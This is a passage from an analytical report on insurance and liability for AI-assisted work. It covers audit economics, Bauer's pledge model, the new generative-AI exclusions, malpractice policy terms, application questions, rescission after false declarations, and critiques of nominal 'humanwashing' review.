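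One remedy is to leave part of the loss with the firm. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) showed that the best policy includes a deductible, a part of each loss that the customer pays, when the insurer cannot observe precautions that make accidents less likely. In the example, a firm that bears a fixed percentage of every claim will keep up its review only if that percentage is above about 69% ($120,000 ÷ $175,000), which would leave it with very little insurance.

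Audits let the insurer offer more cover without weakening the firm's incentive to review well. Suppose the firm pays 40% of each claim, and after each audit the insurer sets the premium to match the losses expected from the review it found. If the insurer audits in 48% of years, the firm is still insured for 60% of each claim but bears about 69% of the cost of poor review on average (40% directly, and 48% of the other 60% through its premium).

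Professional liability cover often does not follow the theory. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, noted that American physicians typically had almost complete cover. She argued that courts make mistakes about negligence, so even careful doctors want insurance and a legal defence. If doctors paid part of each claim, their insurers would also have less reason to fight it. A radiologist with full cover has little direct financial stake in one missed bleed, so the insurer gains more from observing the review.

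### Which evidence is worth collecting

Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analyses separately the case in which the insurer observes care and the case in which it does not. Most evidence about human review falls between the two, because it reveals only some information about the reviewer's care. Holmstrom worked out when such imperfect evidence can improve a contract. Economists credit this result, known as the informativeness principle, to both Shavell and Holmstrom.

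Suppose a contract already depends on an outcome x, such as the year's claims, and the insurer could also use some evidence y, such as a test score. Let a be the level of care. The evidence has no value if the joint probability of x and y can be written as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a).

Only the second factor depends on care, and it doesn't contain y, so once the insurer knows the claims, the evidence gives no further information about how careful the firm was. In every other case, a contract that uses the evidence can make both sides better off if the evidence is free.

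If a careful firm and a careless one approve outputs at the same pace, an insurer can't tell them apart from logs that record a name and a time for each approval. Each firm can show 10,000 approvals, and storing them in a tamper-evident hash chain doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the outputs. The insurer can distinguish the firms by their scores on a hidden test, in which errors are deliberately added to the outputs, because those scores depend directly on how well people review.

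For firms of this size, the claims record is itself fairly good evidence of how carefully they review AI outputs. The careful firm has a 36% chance of a year without claims, compared with 1% for the careless firm. But for firms a tenth as large, the chances are about 90% and 63%, so a year without claims is only weak evidence of careful review. Claims may also take years to arrive. Other evidence about review is therefore most useful for small firms, but their premiums are too small to pay for much auditing. In this example, the careful small firm's expected claims are only $5,000 a year.

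Claims depend on the quality of the AI as well as the reviewers. The third firm in the earlier example has equally poor reviewers but an AI error rate of only 0.2%, so its expected claims are just $45,000 and it looks like the best risk of the three. If its developer then released a version that was wrong 1% of the time, expected claims would rise to $225,000, because the reviewers would still miss 90% of the errors. An insurer that measured the AI's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate separately could see this risk in advance.

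Holmstrom gives the related example of a repairman who maintains a machine. If the owner can tell which part failed, the repairman should earn more when the fault was outside his control. An insurer could likewise treat a firm more leniently if its reviewers had performed well and a faulty software update caused its claims.

The principle leaves out the cost of collecting evidence. Holmstrom suggests saving money by checking at random or only after a bad outcome. Rare checks can work if they are accurate and the penalty is high. If a firm saves $120,000 by neglecting review and has a 10% chance of being audited, the penalty must exceed $1.2 million to deter it, and a small firm may be unable to pay that much. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found that the gains from more precise evidence fall towards zero as the underlying incentive problem weakens.

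### A pledge backed by an insurer

The insurer's knowledge can also matter to the firm's clients. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer adds an insurer to the contracts described earlier, in which a firm promises a client a fixed sum (a liability pledge) if an AI error gets through. A large enough pledge suggests skilled reviewers, because a firm that has them expects to pay out less often.

The pledge signals skill only when the client's stakes fall within a certain range. If a job is small, the extra fee a firm earns for being thought competent does not cover the cost of the pledge, even for a skilled firm. If a job is very large, the extra fee is so high that an unskilled firm would also make the pledge and accept the payouts. Between these limits, only skilled firms make the pledge. The width of the range depends on how much more the pledge costs an unskilled firm than a skilled one.

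Insurance can shrink that difference in cost. Suppose the firm bears a share r of each payout and the insurer bears the rest. The insurer adds a loading λ to expected losses to cover its costs and profit, so a loading of 0.2 means a premium 20% above expected losses. Its audit reveals the firm's true skill with probability q, which Bauer calls the audit's precision. Otherwise, the insurer charges a standard rate. For each extra dollar of expected payouts that poor review causes, the firm then pays on average

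r + (1 + λ)(1 − r)q.

The first term is the firm's own share, and the second is the increase in its premium, which happens only if the audit reveals the problem. With no audits and full insurance, both are zero, so the pledge costs skilled and unskilled firms the same and clients learn nothing from it.

The pledge must also be one that the firm and the insurer can pay. If the firm has set aside capital W and the insurer has committed capacity K, the pledge cannot exceed W/r or K/(1 − r), whichever is lower. Bauer multiplies the largest possible pledge by the expression above to get what he calls effective informational capacity, which determines the width of the range. The best share for the firm to retain follows in three steps:

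1. If r is below W/(W + K), the insurer's money sets the limit. Informational capacity is Kr/(1 − r) + (1 + λ)qK, which rises as the firm retains more.
2. If r is above W/(W + K), the firm's own money sets the limit. Informational capacity is W + (1 + λ)qW(1 − r)/r, which falls as the firm retains more. Without audits, the second term disappears and the capacity stays at W.
3. The maximum is therefore at r = W/(W + K), where the pledge is W + K and informational capacity is **W + (1 + λ)qK**.

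Suppose the firm has $1 million, the insurer commits $2 million and the loading is 20%. The best share to retain is one-third, which allows a pledge of $3 million.

| Share the firm retains | Largest pledge | Informational capacity, no audits | Informational capacity, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 33.3% | $3 million | $1 million | $2.2 million |
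| 50% | $2 million | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Without audits, the insurer's $2 million does not raise the maximum, because the firm can pledge three times as much as it could alone but bears only a third of the cost of poor review. Under the values in Bauer's scenario, each $1 million of informational capacity lets one pledge separate skilled from unskilled firms over a range of stakes $750,000 wide. Audits with a precision of 0.5 would widen that range to $1.65 million.

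### Class rating and leaked audits

Extra capacity without audits can still let firms make pledges on larger jobs, depending on how the insurer sets its standard rate. Under class rating, the insurer prices a whole profession together, before it knows which firms will make pledges. The alternative in Bauer's model, which he calls experience rating, is to price only the firms that make pledges. He considers class rating closer to how professional liability insurance works.

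Under class rating, a skilled firm pays a premium based partly on the losses of unskilled firms. In the two-firm example, this extra premium subsidizes the careless firm. In Bauer's model, the insurer keeps it, because only skilled firms go on to make pledges. In his main scenario, an insurer that does no audits pays out 26 cents in claims for each dollar of premium, compared with 80 cents if its audits are perfect. Skilled firms keep 49% of the gains from signalling if the insurer does no audits and 97% if its audits are perfect.

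The high premium also makes pledges more expensive for everyone, which shifts the range of jobs for which a pledge works towards larger jobs without widening it. In the same scenario without audits, raising the insurer's capacity from 1.8 to 100 units raises the largest such job from 2.02 to 52.55 units under class rating, but only to 5.67 units if the insurer prices pledging firms alone. Skilled firms can no longer signal their skill on smaller jobs, and because they pay more to insure their pledges, they have less reason to keep their reviewers in practice.

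Bauer concludes that an insurer acting alone would choose no audits, because they cost money and, under class rating, remove the subsidy it collects. The firm and its clients would benefit from some auditing, but the insurer doesn't receive that benefit unless somebody pays for it. This result depends on the insurer keeping its skilled customers. In the market Rothschild and Stiglitz describe, a rival could offer those firms a better deal. Bauer acknowledges that competition could push class rating towards the alternative as firms that make no pledges leave the pool.

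Audit results may also reach clients. For example, a firm bidding for a contract may have to disclose its insurance terms, and a low premium after an audit suggests that its reviewers are good. The client then has less reason to pay extra for a pledge, although the firm still has to bear the pledge's cost. In the class-rated scenario, if none of the insurer's information leaks to clients, pledges are available for the largest share of jobs when audits are perfect. If 35% leaks, the audit precision that maximizes this share is 0.82, and if 95% leaks it is 0.155, because more precise audits make the pledge redundant for too many clients.

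Redundancy makes the pledge less useful as a signal, but it doesn't necessarily hurt the client, who may learn about the firm's skill without paying for one. The client could still lose the compensation that the pledge would have provided.

### How far to trust the model

The main formula is easy to check, but the assumptions are more open to dispute. The model assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, each firm chooses between one fixed pledge and none, and the insurer does not screen applicants before offering cover. It also assumes that audits are unbiased and that firms cannot renegotiate a pledge after an error. Bauer's main results leave out the possibility that courts will refuse to enforce very large pledges. The conditions that let a pledge separate skilled from unskilled firms can also support an outcome in which no firm makes one.

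Bauer's numbers come from scenarios, and he states that none is an estimate. In his main scenario, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs, and skilled reviewers rescue 84% of the failures while unskilled ones rescue 17%. He notes that no study has measured how the catch rate depends on continued practice, although in his model a firm can build and lose that skill. An auditor who relies on the same AI models as the firm could also miss the same failures as those models.

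Bauer declares in *The Institutional Window* (2026) that he has a compliance firm and a book for practitioners. Both give him a commercial interest in firms documenting and certifying their reviewers' skill. That is a reason to examine the assumption that audits can measure this skill, but it does not affect the algebra.

### When insurers really check

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects evidence on when insurers reduce harm and when they merely pay for it. Trout works at a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The article is mainly about catastrophic risks from the developers of the most advanced AI, but much of its evidence comes from other kinds of insurance.

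The closest parallel to auditing reviewers may be car insurance that monitors driving. Trout cites a US study by Jin and Vasserman in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and became 30% safer still once monitored. But a device in a car can easily record speed and braking on every trip, while measuring what share of errors a reviewer catches requires someone to know the right answers.

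Inspection is much closer in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. It has few customers, each of which could cause an enormous loss, and a monopoly on some of the cover that plants must have. Insurers in competitive markets have less reason to invest in prevention, because a rival can wait until a customer has become safer and then offer it a lower premium.

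In other markets too, policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate amount of attention, according to people in the industry whom Trout consulted. Smaller customers tend to get standard cover and little individual scrutiny. Trout reports that technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in technology services, typically costs between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit. A $1 million policy would therefore bring in only $3,000 to $30,000 a year, which leaves little for testing reviewers.

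When a risk is new but individual losses are small, insurers often offer limited cover and wait for claims data instead of studying the risk first. They may underprice the cover to win customers and gather data faster. This could work for common AI mistakes that quickly lead to claims, but it works badly for errors that surface years later, because the reviewers and the software may have changed by then.

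Insurers can also pay less in claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research in which cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, and employment insurers focused on helping employers avoid lawsuits. This is especially a risk where liability depends on negligence, as it usually does for reviewers and deployers. An insurer might save more by teaching a hospital to keep tidy approval logs than by testing how many errors its radiologists catch, since a poor test result could help a patient in court. Trout argues that strict liability gives insurers more reason to prevent harm, because they have less to gain from arguing about whether a customer was careful. Insurers may also hesitate to help with safety because courts can hold them liable if they do it badly.

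This evidence gives some support to Bauer's view that more insurance money does not by itself lead to more auditing, but not to the stronger claim that insurers left to themselves never audit. It also suggests that most organisations that use AI for routine decisions will get little scrutiny, because there are many of them, their policies are fairly small and each error usually causes a limited loss. A large hospital group is a better candidate for close monitoring than a small clinic.

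Small professional firms might be better served by a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout reports that nearly all the most prominent cases of insurers succeeding as private regulators involve mutuals, and cites research on mutuals that cover large US law firms. Members share the savings from fewer claims, and they know enough about each other's work to judge whether a colleague's review is any good. A mutual could also spread the cost of writing seeded errors across its members, so that firms that could not pay for testing alone could afford it.

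## What do insurers now exclude, cover and ask for?

Since 2025, US insurers have made thousands of state filings for clauses that exclude losses connected with generative AI. The standard clauses make no exception for output that a person has carefully reviewed. Most professional liability policies, which cover the mistakes of lawyers, accountants and similar professionals, still don't mention AI. Some insurers ask applicants how they check AI output, but a firm can often answer truthfully without showing that its reviewers catch any errors. None of the insurers discussed here publishes a premium or discount that depends on verified review.

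### Which policy covers a missed error

Insurers sort liability by the kind of loss, so different policies may cover the same lapse by a reviewer. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury to other people and damage to their property (Coverage A), as well as "personal and advertising injury", such as libel (Coverage B). Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) or malpractice cover, pays when negligent advice or services cause a loss.

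Chubb's guide for insurance buyers, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, matches AI incidents to policies. If an AI system gives wrong instructions and a customer loses money, the claim usually belongs under professional or technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover and rarely under general liability. Claims over biased hiring belong under employment practices cover. Most of the human-reviewed decisions that matter in law and finance therefore fall under professional policies, while the best-known AI exclusions are in general liability.

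Until recently, few policies of either kind mentioned AI, so they covered AI losses on the same terms as other losses. Insurers call this "silent AI". According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, insurers are now narrowing each type of policy separately, so some losses may not be covered by any of them.

### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most US general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which are clauses that amend a policy:

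| Endorsement | Part of the policy | Loss it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, such as a building after handover | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. The one-page text of CG 35 08, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), consists of an exclusion with no exceptions and a definition of generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses".

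Courts read "arising out of" broadly, requiring a causal connection but not a direct one, according to *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply to the claim.

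A chatbot is clearly generative, but the definition leaves some doubt about older kinds of AI, such as a tool that highlights a suspected bleed on a head scan. An insurer could call the highlighted region a "response", and a hospital could reply that the tool only sorts images.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

The US insurer W.R. Berkley has removed that doubt with an "absolute" exclusion for E&O, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies, the last of which cover people who manage benefit plans. According to Crawford, the clause removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI, whether proven or only alleged. The clause defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which would include the tool that highlights bleeds and most credit-scoring models.

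The insurance lawyer Jonathan Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a talk to the Lloyd's Market Association, showed the full text of an absolute exclusion with the same opening words. The exclusion applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so an accountant could lose cover because a client or subcontractor used it. It also lists claims about "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence". This includes a claim that reviewers merely clicked "approve", so the clause removes cover for the failed review as well as the faulty output.

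Other insurers' exclusions are about as broad. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) quotes a policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. The law firm advises policyholders to have the clause deleted, or at least limited to claims "for" the negligent use of AI. The original wording might let an insurer refuse a claim about professional services because the insured had used AI in its marketing. *Policyholders should negotiate to limit AI exclusions at renewal*, by the consumer group United Policyholders, warns of this risk with a similar phrase.

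### Why proof of careful review does not restore cover

An insurer or court normally decides whether a policy covers a loss in three steps. It checks whether the policy's basic promise includes that kind of loss, then whether an exclusion removes it and, if so, whether an exception to the exclusion restores the cover. How careful the policyholder was matters only if the policy's wording makes it relevant.

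Suppose a furniture company uses a chatbot to write the safety instructions for a bunk bed. The draft gives a maximum load of 180 kg instead of 80 kg. A qualified safety manager spends two hours reviewing the draft and corrects several mistakes but misses this one. The bed collapses and injures a child. If the company's policy includes the CG 35 08 endorsement, its insurer can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because the wrong figure came from the chatbot. The manager's review record may help the company defend itself against the family's claim, but the endorsement has no exception for reviewed instructions.

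The record could even help the insurer, which normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. A tamper-evident log linking the approved instructions to the chatbot's draft is good evidence of where the error came from. A company that kept no drafts could more easily dispute that AI was involved.

The company may also have to pay its own lawyers. US liability insurers usually have to defend a lawsuit if any part of it might be covered, but a broad enough exclusion can remove that duty. The company could then spend $300,000 on its defence and not get it back, even if it wins because its review was careful.

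The company can argue that the injury arose from the manager's mistake, and Crawford notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. That principle conflicts with the broad reading of "arising out of", and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new clauses to produce a generation of disputes about their scope. But the argument is weak in this example, because the manager only failed to catch the chatbot's error. It would be much stronger if the chatbot had written 80 kg and the manager had changed it to 180 kg. A record of each version could then preserve the cover by showing that the manager introduced the error.

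Careful review matters far more if a policy's AI exclusion has an exception for supervised AI. WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a press release about architects' and engineers' insurance, claims that such an exception is the most common result of negotiating over an AI exclusion, but this is a marketing claim that would need actual policies to support it. Many US states require the policyholder to prove that an exception applies, so a firm that reviewed its work carefully but kept no record could lose cover that a firm with good records would keep.

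### How widely insurers use the exclusions

The most detailed count of generative AI exclusions, reported by Rosanes, comes from the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage. By 31 July 2026, it had found 4,078 records of these exclusions in filings with regulators in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were already in force. New filings peaked in February 2026, when insurers made 413.

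These figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer that files one clause in 40 states could account for 40 records, and a filing only lets the insurer use the clause. In July 2026 the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said that actual use might remain unclear until more policies came up for renewal (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). According to the broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. A prediction that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately deserves little weight because it came from a company selling replacement cover.

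Exclusions are less common in professional liability (E&O) insurance. In May 2026, brokers told Insurance Insider US they had seen broad AI exclusions on policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, but most E&O policies still did not mention AI. The insurer Hamilton had introduced broad exclusions in 2024. One broker said insurers were reluctant to damage long relationships with corporate clients by excluding AI before they understood how those clients used it.

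Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some UK insurers were starting to state expressly that their policies cover AI, while US insurers remained focused on exclusions.

### Medical and legal policies

Malpractice cover has the clearest example of a written term that depends on human review. Medical Protection, a member-owned organisation that defends and indemnifies clinicians, does not help with matters arising from "fully autonomous" AI. It defines this as AI over which a clinician "does not maintain oversight or final decision-making authority". It also says AI must support clinical judgement, not replace it.

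A radiologist who must approve every report clearly has the final decision. If software sends reports by itself and a doctor samples them a week later, the doctor may not be able to rely on Medical Protection. A radiologist who approves each report in two seconds is a harder case, because they have the authority to decide, but Medical Protection could argue that someone who never reads the reports is not maintaining oversight. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Medical Protection's term mainly concerns the clinician's power over the AI and sets no minimum standard for using that power.

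A senior executive of The Doctors Company, a US malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the insurer had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. She said that some competitors were adding special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI.

*Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, from the malpractice insurer ALPS, says that lawyers' policies typically have no AI exclusion either. But these policies cover "professional services", and ALPS warns that an insurer could argue that a lawyer who blindly relied on a chatbot didn't provide any. The insurer might also treat a deliberate decision not to check the output as an intentional act, which policies commonly exclude. A lawyer who can show reasonable care is in a better position on both points. Sean Burke, a broker interviewed in IA Magazine's *How Generative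 AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, expects insurers to pay claims where firms have human oversight, review and protocols.

The argument about professional services would exclude ordinary carelessness, such as failing to check a source, which is what people buy malpractice insurance to cover. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, cites an English case in which the judge said that using AI-invented cases without verifying them amounts to negligence. A court might still accept the insurer's argument where a chatbot did all the work and the lawyer only forwarded it.

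Law firms can't easily pass this risk to their AI vendors. Testudo, an AI insurance firm quoted by Insurance Insider US, says vendors transfer liability to the law firm, which takes it on by reviewing the output before anyone else sees it. A law firm whose policy has an absolute exclusion would then be responsible for the review and uninsured if it failed.

As a middle course, the Lloyd's Market Association suggests that an underwriter might cover a person's failure to detect an AI error but not a fault in the firm's own systems. Under such a policy, a firm would want to prove that somebody reviewed the output, even though that person missed the error.

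The association also notes that it can be unclear whether repeated errors count as one claim or many. Suppose the same AI mistake appears in 40 client reports and costs each client $50,000, or $2 million in all. The firm's policy pays up to $1 million per claim, with no overall cap, after the firm pays the first $10,000 of each. The insurer pays $1 million if the mistake counts as one claim and $1.6 million (40 × $40,000) if it counts as 40. If the firm's staff reviewed each report separately, the firm could argue that they made 40 separate mistakes. The insurer would answer that there was one original cause, and the outcome would depend on the policy's wording.

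### What application forms ask

The most specific questions about human review come from lawyers and trade bodies that advise insurers, and insurers may not ask them. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* quotes two questions from an application form that Philadelphia Indemnity uses, one on what share of revenue comes from AI software or services and one on whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content. Neither question covers whether anyone checks that content.

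By contrast, Jonathan Hopkins, the Lloyd's Market Association and *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, all suggest that insurers ask about human review. A firm whose review is only nominal could answer each of their questions truthfully and still reassure the insurer.

| Who suggests it | Question | Truthful answer from a firm with nominal review |
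|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Hopkins | Who would check the output, and what are their qualifications? | "A solicitor with 15 years' experience" |
| Browne Jacobson | Is there always a human reviewer for important decisions or work? | "Yes, the system requires an approval" |
| Lloyd's Market Association | What procedures are in place to assess outputs for accuracy? | "Our written policy requires staff to check each one" |

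Insurers could learn more by asking how many outputs each reviewer checks in a day, how long each check takes, and how many deliberately planted errors the reviewer caught in the latest test. Firms would find these questions harder to answer without evidence, and an insurer could later compare the answers with the firm's logs.

Insurers are asking more about AI. The owner of an English law firm told the Law Gazette that they couldn't believe how many questions about it were on their renewal form, which asked about policies, risk plans and how staff used AI. But Burke says that the questioning in the US is still "largely a check-the-box" matter. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, has begun to see insurers look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients and for logging and auditing of AI output. He described the trend as directional but could not confirm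 that governance was a "standardized or decisive underwriting criterion", according to Andrews in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*.

Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports that underwriters increasingly refuse technology E&O claims under clauses that exclude "unvetted machine-learning decisions". If a policy uses those words, the firm has a strong reason to keep proof of vetting. How much vetting is enough would depend on how the policy defines it. Without a definition, the firm and the insurer would probably dispute whether a two-second approval counts.

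### Insurance sold specifically for AI

Some insurers sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly insures losses caused by AI, but much of it has little to do with human review. Life Insurance International describes an addition to AXA XL's cyber policy for companies that develop their own generative models. It covers negligent use of copyrighted material and attacks that corrupt training data. The cyber insurer Coalition covers reputational harm from deepfakes. Neither would help a hospital whose doctor approved an AI's wrong diagnosis.

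Testudo's product is closer to that problem. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by a US association of insurance agents before the product's launch, lists what triggers payment:

- another party's financial loss from negligent errors or misstatements in AI output
- bodily injury or property damage caused by reliance on AI output
- claims for defamation or infringement of intellectual property
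- unintentional disclosure of protected information in AI output

Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it covers claims that arrive while it is in force. Testudo sells it to companies that deploy AI, not to those that develop or customise AI models for sale.

Big I also reports that the policy involves no "invasive, time-consuming audits". The lack of audits makes the policy easier to sell, and Testudo can use other information, such as its database of AI lawsuits, to set prices. But lawsuit data describes industries and types of use, so it can't show whether a particular applicant's reviewers catch 80% of errors or 10%.

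Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's, and the reinsurer Munich Re offer dedicated AI insurance, according to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Such cover can be designed to pay out when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. The insurer needs tests of the system but may not need to know anything about the people who review its output. For example, a policy might cover a hospital if its scanning tool's error rate rose from 1% to 3%, but not if its radiologists became careless while the tool stayed the same.

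A policy that expressly covers AI can also provide less cover than one that doesn't mention it. Brokers told Insurance Insider US that some insurers provide AI cover through sub-limits, which are lower caps for one kind of loss. If a $5 million policy that never mentioned AI gains a $250,000 AI sub-limit, the firm is now certain to have some cover for AI losses, but possibly far less than before. Fenwick makes a similar point about clauses that insure only named scenarios.

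Fenwick describes affirmative AI products as early-stage and not widely adopted. In August 2026, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product filled the gap left by the ISO exclusions. An admitted product comes from an insurer that a state has licensed to sell it there, and state guarantee funds usually protect customers if the insurer fails. Large companies can instead insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own. A captive can observe review more easily than an outside insurer because it can freely inspect its parent's review records, but the group still bears the loss.

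### Whether verified review lowers the premium

Predictions and proposals about pricing are easier to find than actual prices. Burke expects that within 12 to 18 months, law firms without documented protocols will no longer get the most competitive terms. Even if he is right, insurers would be rewarding firms for having a written review protocol, which a firm can produce in an afternoon.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should require good governance before they provide full cover, as they do for cybersecurity. It suggests that advanced compliance could earn lower premiums. Its list of good practices includes checking data quality, testing for bias and planning for incidents, but not measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch.

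Chubb advises buyers to ask what evidence of board-level governance "will improve terms", which implies that such evidence might improve them. An underwriter could therefore already be giving a discount to a firm whose reviewers did well in tests. But the discount would be negotiated privately, so other firms could not use it to decide whether testing their own reviewers was worth the money.

### When a declaration of review is false

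If a firm states on its application that a person reviews every AI output, and the insurer discovers after a claim that nobody did, a US insurer may be able to rescind the policy, cancelling it from the start. The rules vary by state. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application questions* explains that rescission generally requires a materially false statement, and that an unintentional one can be enough. A central question is whether the underwriter would have accepted the risk if it had known the truth. The false statement must be material to the risk insured, but not necessarily to the claim, so a clinic that lied about AI review could lose cover for a surgical error that involved no AI.

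In March 2022 the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed an application to Travelers for cyber insurance. He also signed a separate form attesting that the company required multi-factor authentication (JD Supra, 2022), which means logging in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

Criminals attacked ICS with ransomware in May. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had the extra protection only on its firewall, not on the server that was attacked. In July, Travelers sued to rescind the $1 million policy, saying it would not have issued the policy had it known about the unprotected server (Reed Smith, 2022). In August, the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, with no cover for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). Because ICS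 agreed, no judge had to decide whether its statement was false or material, so the case serves as a warning but sets no precedent on either point.

The comparison with human review is strongest where a firm has no reviewers, or where its software sends out output before anyone can see it. An investigator could establish that from system settings, as Travelers did with the login protection. The comparison is weaker where an employee clicked "approve" on every output without checking it, because the firm can say that its declaration was literally true. The insurer would then have to show that "review" meant something more, and the form may not have defined the word.

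Travelers alleged that ICS's statement was untrue when ICS signed it. But a firm might review its output carefully when it applies in March, and by September its reviewers might be approving outputs without checking them. Its declaration would have been true when it was made, so the insurer would need a term requiring the firm to keep up the review throughout the policy. Chubb tells buyers to ask whether the fraud controls that an underwriter expects, such as calling back to confirm a payment, "will be warranties", meaning binding promises in the policy. Buyers could usefully ask the same about human review.

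The insurer may also find it harder to prove that the declaration affected its decision. By 2022 most cyber insurers required multi-factor authentication, so Travelers could plausibly say that it would have refused to insure ICS. An insurer that asks about AI review as a formality, and charges the same whatever the answer, has a weaker case that a truthful answer would have changed its decision.

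In English law, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk. If the business carelessly fails to do so and the insurer would otherwise have charged more, the insurer can reduce each claim payment to the share of the higher premium that the business actually paid. Suppose the careless firm from the earlier example, whose expected claims are $225,000 a year, gets the careful firm's premium of $50,000 by wrongly describing its review. If the insurer would otherwise have charged $225,000, it would owe 50/225, or about 22%, of each claim, which is about $11,100 on a $50,000 claim. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium.

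Different rules apply if a firm promises to review AI outputs and breaks that promise during the policy. Under the same Act, breach of a warranty suspends cover until the firm puts the problem right. For many terms, the insurer also cannot use a breach to refuse or reduce a claim if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. A hospital that stopped reviewing AI-generated letters could therefore still claim for a visitor's fall on a wet floor. It would struggle to claim for a harmful letter, even if reviewers catch only 40% of such errors, because going without review could have increased the risk. The hospital might defeat the patient's negligence claim by arguing that a review would probably have missed the mistake, but that argument would not stop the insurer from relying on the breach.

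Rescission can also hurt people who had no part in the false statement. If an insurer rescinds a small clinic's policy, an injured patient may win damages that the clinic can't pay. English solicitors' compulsory insurance avoids this by barring the insurer from cancelling cover for misrepresentation. The insurer pays the client and can then, in some circumstances, try to recover the money from those responsible.

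## What should happen where review cannot be verified?

A review that exists only on paper can leave people worse off than no review, because it helps an organisation justify using a faulty system and then shifts the blame to the reviewer. Ben Green argued this about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Wilson and colleagues quote in their paper on humanwashing. Green objects that oversight policies rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape responsibility for the harm.

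Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 applications a year by hand and gets 300 of them wrong. A supplier offers cheaper software that would get 500 wrong. The office would normally turn the software down, but buys it on condition that an officer reviews every output. If the review is nominal and catches only 10% of the errors, 450 wrong decisions remain each year, 150 more than before.

The damage in this example comes from the decision to buy the software. If the office would have bought it anyway, even a nominal review would help slightly, provided the officers corrected more wrong decisions than they introduced. Green's objection is therefore strongest where the promise of review persuades an office to buy, and it is unclear how often that happens. Wilson and colleagues give no figures. Kasneci and Kasneci call the same problem "fictional human oversight", an arrangement that looks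 supervised although the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement, but their paper is a perspective and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone told that a system has a human in the loop should ask what effect that person has on its decisions and whether any work demonstrates the effect. They consider the claim likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect.

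### What imperfect review preserves

Defenders of imperfect review can reply that it still corrects some errors, gives people someone to appeal to and makes somebody answerable for the decision.

The claim about correction is weaker than it sounds. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone where the people were better. Adding a reviewer to a very accurate system may therefore lower its accuracy. The survey covers many ways of combining people and AI, so it does not show whether a particular review process would do so.

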